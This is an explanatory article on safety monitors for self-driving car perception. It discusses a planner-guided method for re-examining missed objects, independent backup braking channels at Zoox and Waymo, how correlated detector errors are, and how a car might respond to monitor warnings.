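A warning about a whole frame doesn't give the position of the missed object, which the car needs to brake for it or steer around it. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds the object itself. Drivers check their blind spot before changing lanes, even when a car is unlikely to be there, because one would change what they do. The method applies the same idea to a camera system.

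The system first runs a detector on a small, low-resolution copy of the image, 320 pixels across. From the objects found, a simple planner chooses one of three actions: keep going, slow down, or brake hard. The software then places a hypothetical vehicle at many points on the road, one at a time, and checks whether the planner's action would change. If S is the list of detected objects and π(S) is the action, the points that matter are

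Z(S) = {x : π(S with an object added at x) ≠ π(S)}.

This calculation does not require any sign of an object in the image. The software cuts out the part of the image that covers these points, runs the detector on it at three times the resolution, and updates the object list. If the action changes, it repeats the process, for up to three rounds.

The planner slows the car when an object requires braking of at least 1.0 metre per second squared, and brakes hard when it requires at least 3.5. A car travelling at 10 metres a second needs braking of 10² / (2d), or 50/d, to stop within d metres. If the road looks clear, a stationary object anywhere in the next 50 metres of the car's path would make the car slow down, so the software has to check that whole strip. If the car is already slowing for a truck, only an object within about 14 metres would make it brake hard, so the software has a much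 shorter strip to check.

False alarms need a separate check. If the car is braking hard for an object that isn't there, no added object could make it brake harder, so Z(S) is empty. The software therefore also examines more closely the detections that led to the current action.

For this type of planner, Pham Cong and colleagues prove that the method gives the same action as running the detector on the whole image at the higher resolution. Testing one hypothetical object at a time is enough because the planner responds only to the object that requires the hardest braking, so objects that would not change the action individually cannot change it together. The proof assumes that the detector finds the same objects in a cut-out as in the whole image, and that the cut-outs cover every object that matters. Real images meet these conditions only approximately.

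In tests on nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Argoverse-HD, the method produced the same action as the whole-image detector in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames while processing about a quarter as many pixels. The low-resolution detector alone matched in 79% to 93% of frames, because most frames need no braking.

Of the objects that required braking but that the low-resolution detector had missed, the second look found 41% on nuScenes, 51% on Argoverse 2 and 75% on Argoverse-HD. Searching cut-outs of the same size in random places found only 8% to 18%, so the planner helped choose where to look. For pedestrians and cyclists, the second look found 24% to 45%.

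It found at least 85% of the missed objects that the whole-image detector could find. On nuScenes, the whole-image detector must therefore have failed to find more than half of the missed objects. Running the same kind of detector again doesn't help much with objects it cannot recognise, such as a ladder that was never in its training images.

The method braked in 64.8% of the episodes that required it according to human labels, averaged over the datasets, while the whole-image detector braked in 67.9%. More of the method's braking was necessary, at 64.0% compared with 55.1%. In 465 simulated drives, the method had preventable collisions in about two, the whole-image detector in five, and the low-resolution detector in seven, but these counts are too small to show a reliable difference between the three.

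The method has an advantage over a warning for the whole frame, because an unnecessary second look uses some computing time but doesn't make the car brake. If the second look finds a person, the planner also knows where the person is and can respond as usual. However, the method needs a planner that accepts hypothetical objects, which an end-to-end model with no object list can't do.

### A separate channel with its own perception

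Another option is a second system that can brake the car by itself, like the Volvo emergency brake that Uber switched off in its test cars. It is most useful if it works differently from the first system. A free-space check, for example, takes the lidar points in the strip of road that the car is about to drive through, removes those that belong to the ground, and brakes if enough remain. It does not try to recognise objects, so a person pushing a bicycle can trigger it whether or not she looks like a pedestrian. But a ladder lying flat is only a few centimetres high, so the step that removes the ground may remove the ladder too.

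Zoox (2026) describes an extra collision-checking layer in its robotaxis that uses its own perception and algorithms to decide whether the main system's planned path is safe. According to an advertisement for a job on the team, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, this layer looks for obstacles along the path by processing raw sensor data with geometric methods and deep learning. The geometric methods could detect an object that the main system's networks failed to recognise.

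Waymo describes the layer that checks proposed paths in its cars as a hard backstop that tests them against physical limits and traffic laws. This layer may be less independent, because the model that proposes the paths also supplies signals for checking them, according to Waymo's 2025 account.

### Are the two channels' errors independent?

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes a measure of how much several detectors' errors overlap. It is 1 minus the share of results in each image that every detector gets wrong, averaged over all images. A value of 1 means that for every result, at least one detector was right. The measure gives the best that any combination of the detectors could achieve. A car may do worse, because it needs a rule for choosing which detector's result to use.

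The results from Cao and colleagues show how much a second detector helps in practice. The table gives the share of the lidar detector's misses that the camera detector found, and the share it would have found if the two detectors' errors had been independent.

| Distance from the car | Expected if errors were independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 81% | 67% |
| 10 to 30 m | 58% | 36% |
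| 30 to 50 m | 38% | 18% |
| Over 50 m | 23% | 6% |

A second detector clearly helps close to the car. But a car travelling at 20 metres a second needs about 29 metres to stop even with hard braking, so it must detect a stationary object from farther away than that. At those distances, the camera found less than a fifth of the objects the lidar detector missed. Across all distances, the camera found 27% of the pedestrians the lidar detector missed, compared with an expected 42%.

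Both of these detectors try to recognise objects, so a free-space check might do better on objects that are close and solid but unfamiliar. No comparable public figures exist for the systems in Zoox's or Waymo's cars.

Some conditions affect several sensors at once. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that strong light can both overexpose the cameras and saturate the lidar, and that safety violations became significantly more frequent when this happened. Relying more on the lidar when the cameras fail would not help much in that case. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* notes that a sensor with the wrong calibration can appear to work normally while placing everything in the wrong position. Two channels that use the same calibration data would then make the same error.

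### What the car should do after a warning

Keser and Knoll suggest that a warning could trigger a request for a human to take over or a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping safely. Neither suits a monitor that is wrong most of the time. If 15% of its warnings are right and one miss in 50 is dangerous, only about 0.3% of its warnings concern a dangerous miss. The one-in-50 share is roughly what the figures from Kaul and colleagues suggest for missed cars on nuScenes. By the cost rule described earlier, braking hard at every warning would then make sense only if a collision were more than about 320 times as bad as a false alarm. Hard braking can also cause a collision, as in the Zoox cases that NHTSA investigated.

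Slowing down moderately is less disruptive. If a car slows from 20 to 15 metres a second, the distance it needs to stop at 7 metres per second squared falls from 29 to 16 metres. The fallback rule that Ganiuly and colleagues tested worked this way, but it responded to a vehicle that had vanished from the object list, which is easier to detect than one that was never listed. If false warnings came every two seconds, the car would always drive slowly.

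The easiest response to a warning is to look again, as Pham Cong and colleagues do, or to save the recording. Warnings that are right 15% of the time are a poor reason to brake, but they are a good way to choose frames for people to check. In the example above, reviewers would find 90 misses by checking 585 flagged frames, but would need to check about 9,000 random frames to find as many. TRIM would help much less. At a setting that catches half of the error frames, about 27% of its warnings would be right, less than twice the share of errors among all the test frames.

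A separate emergency brake can act on stronger evidence because it has detected a particular obstacle in the car's path. It still makes mistakes. For example, the backup monitor by Pan and colleagues often failed to brake for crossing pedestrians.

### Monitors in cars on the road

None of the four 2026 designs appears to be in use in a fleet. Their tests used recorded images or lidar data, apart from the simulated drives in *Check Your Blind Spots*. Tesla's customer cars have a monitor for poor camera visibility, but it doesn't check whether the software has missed an object.

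Zoox's collision checker and Waymo's validation layer are the best-documented examples in driverless cars. Zoox's can veto a path the main system has planned (The Next Web, 2026). Both companies describe what their systems are for, but neither has published how often its system stops the car for an object the main software missed, how often it stops the car for nothing, or how often the main software and the second system both fail. Without these figures, which US regulators don't require, outsiders cannot tell how much protection the second system adds. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) notes that the US has no federal performance standards for autonomous vehicles, so the companies largely decide for themselves when their cars are safe enough.

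Zoox also has a separate system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff, who then examine the situation, according to the company's May 2025 recall report to NHTSA. This system could reveal that the car had hit someone the main software missed, but it would not react to the danger that led to the recall, in which a person who has not been hit is lying beside a stopped car.

A collision checker also covers only hazards that its designers count as obstacles. In July 2026, about three weeks before publishing its safety case, Zoox recalled all 105 of its robotaxis because one had failed to detect heavy smoke and driven into an active fire scene in Las Vegas, The Next Web reported. A checker that looks only for solid obstacles could have worked as intended and still let the car drive on.
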